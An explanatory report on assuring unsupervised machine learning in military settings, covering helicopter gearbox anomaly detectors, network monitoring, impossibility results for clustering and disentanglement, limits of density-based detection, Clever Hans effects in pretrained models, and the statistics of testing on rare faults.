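# Assuring unsupervised machine learning in military operations

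## Unsupervised learning, its military uses and the meaning of assurance

Machine learning builds a computer model from examples, whereas in ordinary programming people write out the rules. In unsupervised learning, nobody has labelled the examples to show, for instance, which engine was about to fail or which login belonged to an intruder. Training produces a summary of how the data usually look, which software can use to group new data or flag data that fit the summary poorly. This approach suits armed forces because they hold enormous amounts of unlabelled data, such as vibration records, network logs and satellite pictures, but very few confirmed examples of the events they most want to catch. Without correct answers in the data, however, it is hard to show that an alarm means what a mechanic or a commander takes it to mean, and a wrong or missing alarm can lead to deaths.

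### Four ways to train a model

In supervised learning, every training example is labelled with the correct answer, and training shrinks the gap between the model's answers and the correct ones. In *The Battle with Data* (2022), the US Marine Corps officer Ryan Whitty points out that labelled data for military purposes often remain scarce, because people have spent less time labelling unusual sensor data than pictures of birds and stop signs. Unsupervised learning needs no labels, but its results are less specific. In Whitty's example, a supervised system might identify a particular type of aircraft, while an unsupervised one only separates vehicles from aircraft.

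Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data themselves. For example, a model predicts a word hidden from a sentence, and the hidden word is the correct answer. Developers pretrain large language models this way on vast amounts of text before adapting them to particular tasks. Reinforcement learning works by trial and feedback. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that observes a situation, takes an action and receives feedback, such as the score in a video game.

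The boundaries between unsupervised, semi-supervised and supervised learning are not sharp. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) classifies anomaly detection as unsupervised learning but adds that supervised and semi-supervised versions exist. Many equipment monitors train only on data from machines that engineers believe to be healthy, so the data already has a kind of label.

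### From data to groups, and from data to an alarm

Clustering is the kind of unsupervised learning that sorts data into groups. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a receiver picks up six radar pulses, at 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 9.2, 9.3 and 9.4 gigahertz, and an analyst uses a common algorithm, k-means, to sort them into two groups. The algorithm starts from two provisional centres, 2.9 and 3.0, and assigns each pulse to the nearer one. This is a bad start, since it leaves 2.9 alone and puts the other five together. K-means then moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives 2.9 and 6.8, and assigns the pulses again. Now 3.0 and 3.1 are closer to 2.9, the averages become 3.0 and 9.3, and further rounds change nothing. The output is two unnamed groups of three pulses, though the algorithm would have returned three groups if the analyst had specified three. The analyst has to find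 out from other sources whether one group is a ship's navigation radar and the other an air-defence battery.

An anomaly detector measures how far a new item lies from normal. Natale, Guglielmin and colleagues, in *Predictive Maintenance for Rotorcraft*, describe one that the manufacturer Leonardo runs on the main gearboxes of about 700 helicopters. Accelerometers in the gearbox housing pick up vibration, and existing software reduces the signals to roughly 1,000 health indices. Engineers chose periods of cruise flight in which nobody had reported a fault or an alarm. They then applied principal component analysis, a technique that replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined ones, and so obtained a compact region of normal behaviour for each of three sections of the gearbox. For every new data point the software computes the distance *d* from the centre of that region. This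 distance is the anomaly score. For the mechanics' benefit Leonardo converts it into a health score that runs the other way, from 100 down to 0:

$$HS = 100 - 100 \times \frac{d - t}{u - t}$$

Here *t* is the distance below which the score stays at 100, and *u* is the distance above which it stays at 0. As an invented example, suppose the centre lies at 10 on one combined measurement and 20 on another, with *t* = 2 and *u* = 10. A flight that measures 13 and 24 lies 5 from the centre (the square root of 3² + 4²) and scores 62.5. A flight that measures 16 and 28 lies 10 away and scores 0. Leonardo sets two thresholds, a warning and an alert, and the system notifies people only after a set number of consecutive points have crossed one. Somebody has to choose all these settings, and stricter ones bring fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

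Other detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on data from healthy equipment tends to rebuild unfamiliar data badly, so the size of the rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) compares this method with supervised fault detection on helicopter engines.

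### Unlabelled data and unattended machines

The word "unsupervised" is confusing because it can also describe a machine that nobody is watching. TechTarget's *The pitfalls of unsupervised AI*, a trade article, defines the term correctly but then discusses missing human oversight, and uses Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing imagery, as an example of what unsupervised AI can do wrong. Maven may well be opaque and have too little oversight, but these problems do not follow from the absence of labels, and a system that identifies kinds of object was most likely trained on labelled pictures anyway.

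Whether a system learns without labels is independent of whether it acts without a person. A gearbox monitor that trains on unlabelled vibration data may only display a line on a mechanic's screen, while a weapon whose image classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs could, in principle, fire with no person involved. Whitty sets out the military's terms for human control. With a human *in* the loop, an operator gives active input to the decision, and with a human *on* the loop, the system acts unless somebody vetoes it.

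### What armed forces use it for

The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Public descriptions often leave out the type of learning, so it is hard to tell how many of these uses involve unsupervised learning. It is easier to work out who would bear the consequences of an error.

| Use | Who suffers from a missed warning | Who suffers from a false one |
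|---|---|---|
| Equipment health monitoring | Crew and passengers of the failing machine | Mechanics who strip a sound gearbox; troops who wait for a grounded aircraft |
| Network intrusion detection | Units whose plans, positions or supplies an intruder can reach | Analysts who lose time; users whose legitimate traffic a defender cuts off |
| Change detection in imagery | Troops who run into a force that nobody reported | Analysts who chase shadows; civilians, if a commander takes an innocent change for a hostile one |
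| Grouping of radio signals | Aircrew who fly into range of a radar that the software merged with a harmless one | Crews who abandon a route because of a threat that does not exist |
| Pretraining of large models | People who rely on a summary that omits the danger | People who act on a danger that the model made up |

Equipment monitoring has a long record, much of it civil. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, concluded from studies in the 1990s that the large amount of data on healthy helicopter parts should favour unsupervised learning, and CAA (2012) covers the in-service evaluation of an anomaly detector for vibration data. Among armed forces, the US Army began to fit sensors to its Apache helicopters in 2005. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) reports that those sensors detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. A senior Army commander said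 that the early detection may have saved two lives. The monitoring was in use in the field, but the case is weak evidence for unsupervised learning in particular. GAO notes that predictive maintenance does not always require AI, and it found that the Army did not regularly use the forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any of its aircraft. It is also unclear whether PANDA, the US Air Force's official system for predictive maintenance, uses unsupervised learning. AFLCMC, the Air Force centre responsible for it, describes machine learning on sensor data and maintenance histories without specifying the kind.

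Engineers may prefer to use confirmed faults where they are available. *Applying Machine Learning-Based Diagnostic Functions to Rotorcraft Safety* (Wade and Wilson, 2017) describes a US Army project to develop supervised classifiers using more than 600 nose-gearbox examples of known condition, just over 40 of them faulty. Leonardo had 18 documented failures across its whole fleet, and Natale and colleagues give that scarcity as their reason for choosing an unsupervised method. They report that the monitor detected more than 80 per cent of the failures, on average 24 flight hours ahead. Their false-alarm figure is less reassuring, because a rate "below one per ten flight hours" is an upper limit that would allow almost 100,000 false alarms in a million hours. Still, the monitor has been fielded at scale, although on a manufacturer's fleet rather than an army's. Raffa Ugolini, Leoni and colleagues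 (2026) continue this research in *Explainable Condition Monitoring via Probabilistic Anomaly Detection Applied to Helicopter Transmissions*.

In November 2023, a cracked gear in a gearbox led to the crash of a V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing eight US airmen. The pilot had flown on despite multiple warnings in the cockpit, according to The Cipher Brief's *Reports Reveal Unaddressed Osprey Risks*. A US Navy review later recommended a vibration monitor for the Osprey's gearboxes, which was then still a proposal for that aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

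Network defence is closer to textbook unsupervised learning. Shipp and colleagues describe a model that establishes a baseline of normal behaviour on a network, so that defenders can treat deviations as possible attacks. The US Army's Panoptic Junction monitors networks for anomalous behaviour. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* reports the start of its year-long trial with US Cyber Command, and the US Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the prototype had an 87 per cent success rate in detecting malicious activity. That rate does not show how many false alarms the tool raises, and neither account establishes that its learning is unsupervised. Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's data platform for network defence, is in service, according to DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*. The Naval Postgraduate School's research project *Characterization and Analysis of Army Cyber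 Data* studies methods for picking out anomalous traffic on that platform.

Whitty proposes that a model could spot a change in imagery of an observed area and trigger other sensors for a closer look. According to GAO, Maven already directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity, so a system with a similar purpose is in use, though it is probably not unsupervised. A model would group radio signals in the same way as the six pulses above, with more measurements for each pulse. Armed forces publish little about the methods their receivers use, so unsupervised grouping of radio signals is best regarded as a proposal.

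Pretraining is a somewhat separate case because it is self-supervised and commercial developers usually do it before anyone has a military task in mind. The military already uses the resulting models. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported in October that US Army Cyber Command was widening its use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and normally run on pretrained language models. A task force had also "mapped out" an entire network-protection team of agents, which seems to describe a plan rather than a working team.

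### What assurance means

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe and effective enough for a stated use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, likewise tie it to evidence that machine learning is "sufficiently safe for its intended use". The definition has to include the use because a monitor that is good enough to help a mechanic decide which gearbox to open first may not be good enough to replace the scheduled inspection.

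*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, says that assurance is not a guarantee. The amount of assurance a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how much harm a failure does, and its exposure, meaning how many copies run and for how long. Dstl warns that with too little assurance, people may use a system while it is still unsafe, or use it too late and lose the benefit.

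Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against the user's real need. Suppose the specification for a gearbox monitor requires it to flag nine in ten faults on a test rig. A monitor that does this passes verification, but it fails validation if its alarms come seconds before the gearbox seizes, because the crew needs time to land. Ashmore and colleagues explain that in machine learning, "validation" instead means the frequent checks that developers run during training to tune the model. A model that a supplier says has passed validation may therefore never have been checked against a soldier's need.

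An assurance case is the structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The main claim might be that the monitor, added to routine inspection, makes a particular fleet safer. It would rest on narrower claims about which faults the monitor catches and how many alarms mechanics can handle, and each of these needs its own test results or maintenance records. Dstl wants the case to include unfavourable evidence as well. Testers should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find nothing, they have probably not looked hard enough. According to the guide, assurance cases also have a weakness when applied to AI. Broad requirements break down into precise, testable ones much less neatly than in conventional engineering, so the pieces of evidence fit together less well.

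### A gearbox monitor for a military fleet

Imagine an army that considers adding an unsupervised vibration monitor, of roughly Leonardo's kind, to the routine inspection of its helicopters. All the numbers are illustrative:

- The fleet makes 100,000 flights, and on 10 of them the helicopter has a developing gearbox fault.
- Routine inspection finds 5 of the 10.
- The monitor flags 9 of the 10.
- The monitor also flags 1 per cent of the healthy flights, or about 1,000.

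The illustrative base rate, meaning how often the condition occurs among all cases, is one flight in 10,000. Such imbalance is normal in this field. Wade and Wilson put healthy components at more than 99 per cent of a typical aviation population. A monitor that never sounded would be right on 99.99 per cent of flights, so overall accuracy is useless here, and false alarms and missed cases need to be counted separately.

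The example simplifies in two ways. It treats every flight as a separate case, although a real fault usually grows over many flights and gives a monitor several chances to detect it. It also assumes that the ground truth, meaning which ten flights actually had the fault, is known. A real army would have to take gearboxes apart to find out, and it has little reason to open the ones that neither the inspectors nor the monitor flagged.

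## What the model learns when there are no labels

The army in the gearbox example wants a monitor that distinguishes dangerous from harmless vibration. The training data do not mark that distinction, so engineers have to train the model on a measure that software can calculate from the data alone, such as how accurately the model can rebuild a typical flight. They then hope that the flights that fit the model badly will be the dangerous ones. Often they are, which is how Leonardo's monitor detected most of the documented failures in its fleet. But the link between unusual and dangerous vibration comes from knowledge about gearboxes, and unlabelled data cannot establish it.

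### What training minimises

Let *x* be the readings from one flight and *r(x)* an autoencoder's rebuilt version of them. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, write the usual anomaly score as the squared distance between the two:

$$o(x) = \|r(x) - x\|^2$$

Training adjusts the network until the average of this quantity over the training flights is as small as possible. A density model works differently. It estimates a probability density *p(x)*, which is high where the training flights crowd together and low where there are few of them, and its anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that density:

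$$o(x) = -\log p(x)$$

Training here also minimises the average score over the training flights. K-means, the clustering method that sorted the radar pulses, minimises the squared distance from each item to the centre of its group, and none of these objectives includes a measure of danger.

Suppose each flight has two readings: the overall vibration and the strength of the tone the gear teeth make as they mesh. All the numbers here are invented. On healthy flights, both readings rise with the load on the gearbox, and the tone stays close to three-quarters of the vibration, so the flights lie near a straight line. A simple autoencoder compresses each pair of readings into one number, the position along that line, and rebuilds every flight as the nearest point on it. A separate density model uses only the tone and treats it as a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, so its score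 is (tone − 6)²/2 + 0.92.

| Illustrative flight | Vibration | Tone | Reconstruction score | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, in bumpy air | 9 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Healthy, in a steep turn that crews rarely fly | 9 | 13 | 25.00 | 25.42 |
| Young crack in a gear | 8 | 7 | 0.64 | 1.42 |

For the steep turn, the nearest point on the line is a vibration of 12 and a tone of 9. The readings differ from that point by 3 and 4, so the squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25. Both scores are very high even though the gearbox is sound. The crack has so far raised the tone only from 6 to 7, and roughly one healthy flight in six has a tone at least that strong. With either score, a threshold low enough to catch the crack would also set off an alarm for both healthy flights.

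Better training would not necessarily help. A network that rebuilt every input perfectly would have zero error and never raise an alarm. If an engineer set k-means to find two groups, it would probably separate heavily loaded flights from lightly loaded ones, because load changes the readings much more than a new crack does.

Knowing how gears fail does help. Cracks keep growing, whereas manoeuvres end, so a monitor can disregard a single steep turn if it follows the trend over many flights or, like Leonardo's, waits for several consecutive points beyond the threshold. A monitor that scores only cruise flight excludes the steep turn from the comparison, but it misses any fault that appears only in a turn. These rules come from engineers' views about faults, not from minimising either score.

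This complicates verification, which compares a system with its specification, because in machine learning the data and the training objective replace much of the specification. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy's aviation command, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that an objective specifies nothing about a system's behaviour except that it must do well on that objective. They ask what, then, the system can be verified against. One partial answer is to set bounds and show that any behaviour within them is safe. For the gearbox monitor, a bound might be that an alarm can add an inspection but the absence of an alarm can never cancel one. Kroll and Berzins caution that even these claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate.

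### How many groups are there?

Several theoretical results make the gap between objective and purpose more precise. The oldest of them concerns clustering. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered procedures that receive only the distances between items and return a division into groups, choosing the number of groups themselves. He proved that no such procedure can satisfy all three of these axioms:

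- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same number, as in a change from metres to feet, leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness.** Every possible division of the items is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

The conflict appears when groups contain smaller groups. For example, if two radars each transmit in two modes, their pulses can form two loose clumps, each made of two tight ones. Richness requires the procedure to return the two radars for some distances and the four modes for others. Consistency requires it to give the same answer whenever the groups in that answer are tight enough and far enough apart. Nested clumps can meet this condition for two groups in one unit of measurement and for four groups in another, but scale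 invariance requires the same answer in both units.

Critics have mostly objected to the consistency axiom. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, in *Clustering Redemption* (2018), observe that when the items in a group move closer together, they may form two visible subgroups. Adding a group would then be natural, but the axiom forbids it. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), attribute the contradiction among Kleinberg's principles to the formalism. They write axioms for a score that rates a given grouping, instead of for the procedure that produces groupings, and in that form the principles no longer contradict one another. They propose several scores that satisfy the principles and are efficient to compute.

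Weakening the consistency axiom helps less. The axiom has two parts, one about tightening groups and one about moving them apart, and according to *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017), each part on its own still conflicts with the other two axioms. Another option is to restrict the data. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) proves that a version of k-means meets all three axioms when the clusters are far enough apart. However, the paper acknowledges that the required gaps are very large, and hostile radars are unlikely to form clusters that far apart.

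The theorem therefore rules out a neutral, all-purpose clustering procedure, but not clustering for a stated purpose. An analyst who fixes the number of groups in advance gives up richness and may lose nothing by it. But the analyst cannot leave the choice of purpose to the algorithm. Someone planning a flight path wants the pulses grouped by radar, into two clusters, while someone cataloguing waveforms wants them grouped by mode, into four, and the distances between pulses give no reason to prefer either grouping. The result matters much less for a gearbox monitor that measures distance from a single region of normal behaviour.

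### Which hidden cause moved the readings?

Load and wear both change the vibration, so a model that separated their effects would be far more useful to a mechanic than a single score for how unusual a flight was. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each number in it changes with only one underlying cause. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can find a disentangled representation for arbitrary data.

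The theorem applies when two or more statistically independent hidden causes produce the data. Infinitely many transformations mix these causes into a new set with exactly the same probability distribution, even though every new cause depends on every old one. Both sets produce the same data, so a method that receives only the data cannot distinguish them. Its answer is therefore entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

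An invented gearbox makes this concrete. Let load *L* and wear *W* be independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and define

$$A = \frac{L + W}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad B = \frac{L - W}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*A* and *B* are also independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that explains the vibration by *A* and *B* therefore fits exactly as well as one that uses load and wear. If an engineer mistook *B* for wear, a badly worn gearbox under heavy load (*L* = 2, *W* = 2) would show *B* = 0, the value for an average gearbox. Real wear does not follow a bell curve, but Locatello and colleagues proved the result for other distributions too. Collecting data from more flights does not help either. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the impossibility holds even with infinite data.

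Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether practical methods happen to favour the right answer, in which case a theorem about arbitrary data might not matter much. They ran six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), on seven sets of simple images whose true causes they knew. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the causes. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the good models. Using labels to find the best settings on one set of images and then applying those settings to another did not help much either, as this did at least as well as a random choice in only about 59 per cent of trials.

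These percentages come from toy images and methods dating from 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence about helicopters. The dependence on the seed is more worrying for assurance. A supplier could run the same training code twice on the same flights with different seeds and get one monitor that separates wear from load and one that does not, and might not be able to tell from the unlabelled flights which was which.

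But the theorem assumes that nobody observes any of the causes and that the data can have any structure. Engineers often have more information than that. If the aircraft records engine torque, for example, the model has a measurement of load and doesn't need to infer it. Locatello and colleagues describe two kinds of extra information as promising, namely which examples belong together and the order in which events happen. The order of events suits gearboxes well because load changes from minute to minute, while wear accumulates over many flights.

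### How unusual is a flight?

Perhaps an army could settle for identifying improbable flights. Density models seem suited to this, but they have sometimes failed in odd ways. For example, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles did not flag pictures of house numbers as unusual. Many researchers blamed poor density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even with perfect estimates.

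Density is the amount of probability per unit of the scale on which somebody measures, so stretching the scale changes it. If *z = f(x)* is a reversible change of scale for a single reading, then

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

In a hypothetical set of healthy flights, vibration *x* is spread evenly between 1 and 10 units. The density is 1/9 everywhere, so no flight is more anomalous than any other. If the engineers switch to a logarithmic scale, *z* = log₁₀ *x*, the density becomes about 0.26 for the quietest flights and 2.6 for the loudest. The quietest flights now look ten times as improbable as the loudest, although the logarithm has neither added nor removed information.

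Le Lan and Dinh generalise this by proving that, for continuous data whose density is positive everywhere, a reversible change of representation can rank the points by density in practically any order, including the exact reverse of the original. When each point has two or more measurements, such a change can even swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution the same. A popular refinement, which flags points whose density is far from the average instead of points whose density is low, fails for the same reason.

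Le Lan and Dinh largely accept the objection that nobody would scramble their own data in this way, but reply that cameras and image-processing software also transform data, and that the designers of these tools did not have anomalies in mind. They also answer a rival account, which attributes the problem to estimation errors by assuming that normal and abnormal data never overlap. They note that even the slightest random noise makes the two overlap.

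The argument is less serious for a gearbox monitor than for a detector that works on raw photographs. Specialists design vibration health indices to respond to known kinds of damage, so the choice of indices already contains some of the knowledge that the density lacks. An assurance case should include this point and the reasons for the choice. The indices offer no such reassurance about kinds of damage that the designers did not anticipate.

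Le Lan and Dinh also describe a remedy, which is to divide the density of normal data by the density of a second, "background" distribution that represents anomalies. A low ratio then marks a flight as suspicious. Any stretching of the scale affects both densities equally and cancels out, so the ranking no longer depends on the representation. This method requires engineers to guess what anomalies look like. If they built the background distribution from test-rig recordings of cracked gears, for example, a steep turn would stop looking like a fault, provided it left a different pattern from a crack. But many armies choose unsupervised learning because they have few such recordings and fear faults that nobody has recorded. Describing the expected faults more exactly makes an alarm more informative, but it also gives engineers less reason to think that the monitor will catch a fault they didn't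 expect.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A detector can do well in tests while relying on irrelevant features. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures by its trainer or other people nearby. The effect was already familiar in supervised learning when Kauffmann and colleagues looked for it in anomaly detection in 2020.

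The researchers trained a density model, an autoencoder and a "deep one-class" model on images of undamaged objects. The deep one-class model measures distance using the features of a network already trained on another task. The main test collection, MVTec, contains photographs of manufactured goods in which people had marked the exact pixels of each defect. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which pixels produced an anomaly score. This method passes the final score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units at each layer roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until every pixel has a share. Dividing a squared distance is simple because each measurement's share is its own squared difference. In the gearbox example, the steep turn's score of 25 splits into 9 for the overall vibration and 16 for the tone.

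The team then compared the highlighted pixels with the marked defects. On bottles, the autoencoder reached a detection accuracy of 95 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. In one picture, a large contamination lay in the middle of the bottle, but the score came from fine details around the outer part. The deep model reached 96.4 on toothbrushes, where the mismatch between detection and explanation was the largest in the study. The mismatch is a crude measure because it subtracts the overlap of two pixel maps from a detection accuracy. A poor explanation method would also inflate it, but the examples are still hard to dismiss.

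Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the errors more to the detectors' structure than to the data. When each example has very many measurements, all distances between examples become similar, and the density model measures little more than the difference from an average picture. On wood, the ordinary grain therefore outweighed the small holes that were the real defect. The autoencoder could rebuild the contamination in the bottle more easily than some of the normal parts around it, much as the autoencoder in the gearbox example rebuilds the cracked flight almost perfectly. The deep model's features leave out some of the ways an object could be abnormal. To reduce these errors, the team put the three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combination relied less on wrong features than the deep model did, but its measured detection accuracy was somewhat lower, so a buyer who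 compared only accuracy would have picked the deep model.

Four years later, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) measured how changed conditions affect such models. The figures below come from this preprint; a journal version followed in 2025. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

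| Model and task | Measure | Original data | Changed or harder data | After repair (original / changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, factory defects | F1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| PatchCore, factory defects | F1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| CLIP, types of truck | Accuracy | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% / 85.0% |
| BarlowTwins, types of fish | Accuracy | 83.1% | 75.6% | No repair reported |
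| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 in X-rays | Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 75.2% | No repair reported |

D2Neighbors is a simple detector that scores a picture by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar defect-free pictures in the training data. The team applied it to five MVTec products. They added a step to the explanation method that converts each picture into coarse and fine patterns and back without changing the prediction. This let them divide the score among levels of detail as well as among pixels. Part of the score came from fine, noise-like detail unrelated to the defects.

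The team then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths away such noise. The detector then missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent, because the noise had been raising the anomaly scores and without it many defective items no longer reached the threshold. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also lost accuracy. The team fixed the problem by blurring every picture slightly, both in training and in use, so that neither detector could rely on fine detail.

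The team simulated the software change, and had picked the five products because D2Neighbors did well on them. The experiment therefore shows that a harmless-looking upgrade can disable a detector that passed its tests, but not how common this is. Kauffmann and colleagues tested only images, although they expect the analysis to extend to other kinds of data. A helicopter fleet could face a similar problem if it switched to a less noisy vibration recorder. If the monitor's scores had partly depended on the old recorder's electrical noise, they would all fall after the upgrade, and the score for a real crack might stay below the threshold.

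The other experiments concern pretrained models. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version further trained on medical images. The team put a simple supervised classifier on top of PubMedCLIP to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The negative examples came partly from one US archive and partly from a mixed public collection, which also supplied all the positive ones. The classifier wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the negative images overall, with no false alarms on the archive's images and 40 per cent on those from the mixed collection. The 40 per cent is ten images out of 25, so the exact rate is uncertain.

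To explain the result, the team used a variant of relevance propagation that takes two images the model represents as similar and finds the pairs of regions responsible for the similarity. For two COVID-19 patients, the similarity came mainly from text printed on the X-rays, and the lungs contributed little. Similarly, CLIP's representation of garbage trucks relied on a logo in the corner of the photographs. When the team inserted such a logo into pictures of every kind of truck, more than half of the classifier's resulting errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. In pictures of anglers with their catch, the BarlowTwins model responded to the angler.

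A comparison network trained on labelled pictures was steadier, losing 0.6 percentage points on the trucks with logos and 2 points on the fish. Here the labels directed the network towards the fish, although years of research on supervised learning have shown that labels do not rule out Clever Hans effects.

The team repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing five of these parts restored the accuracy on trucks with logos to 85 per cent. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2 per cent, with or without logos, so removing too many also removes useful features.

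Explanation methods exposed the dependence on text, which an accuracy figure could not do, and they needed neither a record of where each X-ray came from nor labels for the task. But a person still had to look at the highlighted regions and recognise them as irrelevant. That is easy with printed letters on an X-ray, but with vibration data it takes an engineer who knows which frequencies each gear should produce. An explanation also shows where a score comes from, but not whether the cause is dangerous. In the gearbox example, 36 per cent of the steep turn's score comes from the overall vibration and 64 per cent from the tone, and the crack's score of 0.64 divides in the same proportions. A real monitor with hundreds of indices would give more varied explanations, but somebody would still have to know what a crack looks like in them.

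### How a flaw spreads from a shared model

A pretrained model is expensive to build, so many developers start from the same one. In the X-ray experiment, the classifier had the form

$$f(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x) + \theta$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that the pretrained model produces from an image, and the developer of the new system chooses only the weights *w* and the constant θ. If Φ assigns nearly the same numbers to two kinds of fish, no choice of weights will tell them apart reliably. If printed text strongly affects Φ(*x*), and text correlates with the right answer in the developer's training data, training will make the classifier rely on the text, even if the developer labelled every image correctly.

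The flaw therefore appears in systems that have nothing else in common. If an army buys a vehicle recogniser, a change detector and an image search tool from three companies, and all three tools are built on one vision model with CLIP's sensitivity to lettering, a slogan painted on a truck could mislead all of them. An analyst who took their agreement as confirmation would be counting one error three times. Redundancy would not protect the army here, because it protects against independent faults and these faults have the same source.

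Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the pretrained model itself rather than leaving developers to patch each new system separately, because every system built on the corrected model inherits the correction, just as it would have inherited the flaw. They acknowledge that known flaws can persist in shared models because new releases take time and retraining is costly. Repairing CLIP also required access to the inside of the network. An army that buys a finished product may not have that access, and it may not even know which pretrained model the product uses unless the contract requires the supplier to disclose it.

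## How much testing can show when failures are rare

An army that cannot look inside a product can still test it. For a gearbox monitor, engineers collect vibration recordings from gearboxes whose condition they know. They set the alarm threshold, then run the monitor on the recordings and count its mistakes. Healthy recordings are plentiful, so the number of known faults nearly always limits what the test can show.

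### Setting the threshold

The table shows how missed faults and false alarms might trade off in the illustrative fleet as the threshold changes. The middle row describes the monitor from the running example.

| Threshold (illustrative) | Faulty flights flagged, out of 10 | Healthy flights flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | about 5,000 |
| Medium | 9 | about 1,000 |
| High | 6 | about 100 |

Better sensors or a better model could improve every row, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. This trade-off is worse in maintenance than in many other fields. According to *On false alarm mitigation* (2006), which covers a military aircraft in service, false alarms are especially troublesome in maintenance because monitors have to detect faults while the signs are still weak.

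An army can control the false-alarm rate without having seen a fault. It takes the anomaly scores from past flights and sets the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of the scores exceed it. A few of those flights may have had hidden faults, but at a base rate of one in 10,000 they hardly change the result. These scores do not show how many faults the threshold would catch. A supplier may therefore have estimated its false-alarm rate from 100,000 flights but its detection rate from only 10 flights with faults.

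Researchers often compare detectors over all thresholds at once. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of faults caught against the share of healthy cases flagged. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are real, against recall, the share of faults caught. The areas under both curves help in comparing models, but a fleet has to operate at one threshold, and an average over all thresholds can hide poor performance at that one.

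### How many faulty gearboxes does a test need?

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction *p* of all faults. It catches any one fault with probability 1 − *p*, and it catches *n* independent faults in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a test on *n* faults produces no misses, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every miss rate that would have made such a clean result no more than 5 per cent likely. They therefore need

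$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a claim of 90 per cent detection, *p* is 0.1 and the formula gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 faulty gearboxes and no misses. For 99 per cent, the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299. When *p* is small, the number needed is close to 3/*p*, so cutting the claimed miss rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many faulty gearboxes.

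At the illustrative fleet's fault rate, 29 faults would occur naturally in about 290,000 flights and 299 in about 3 million, which is 30 times the fleet's total number of flights. The army would also have to find all of those faults, including any that the monitor missed.

Allowing one miss raises the number of faulty gearboxes needed to support a claim of 90 per cent detection from 29 to 46. At the same level of confidence, the example monitor's record of 9 out of 10 supports a claim of only about 61 per cent. Even a perfect record on Leonardo's 18 documented real-world failures would support a claim of only about 85 per cent.

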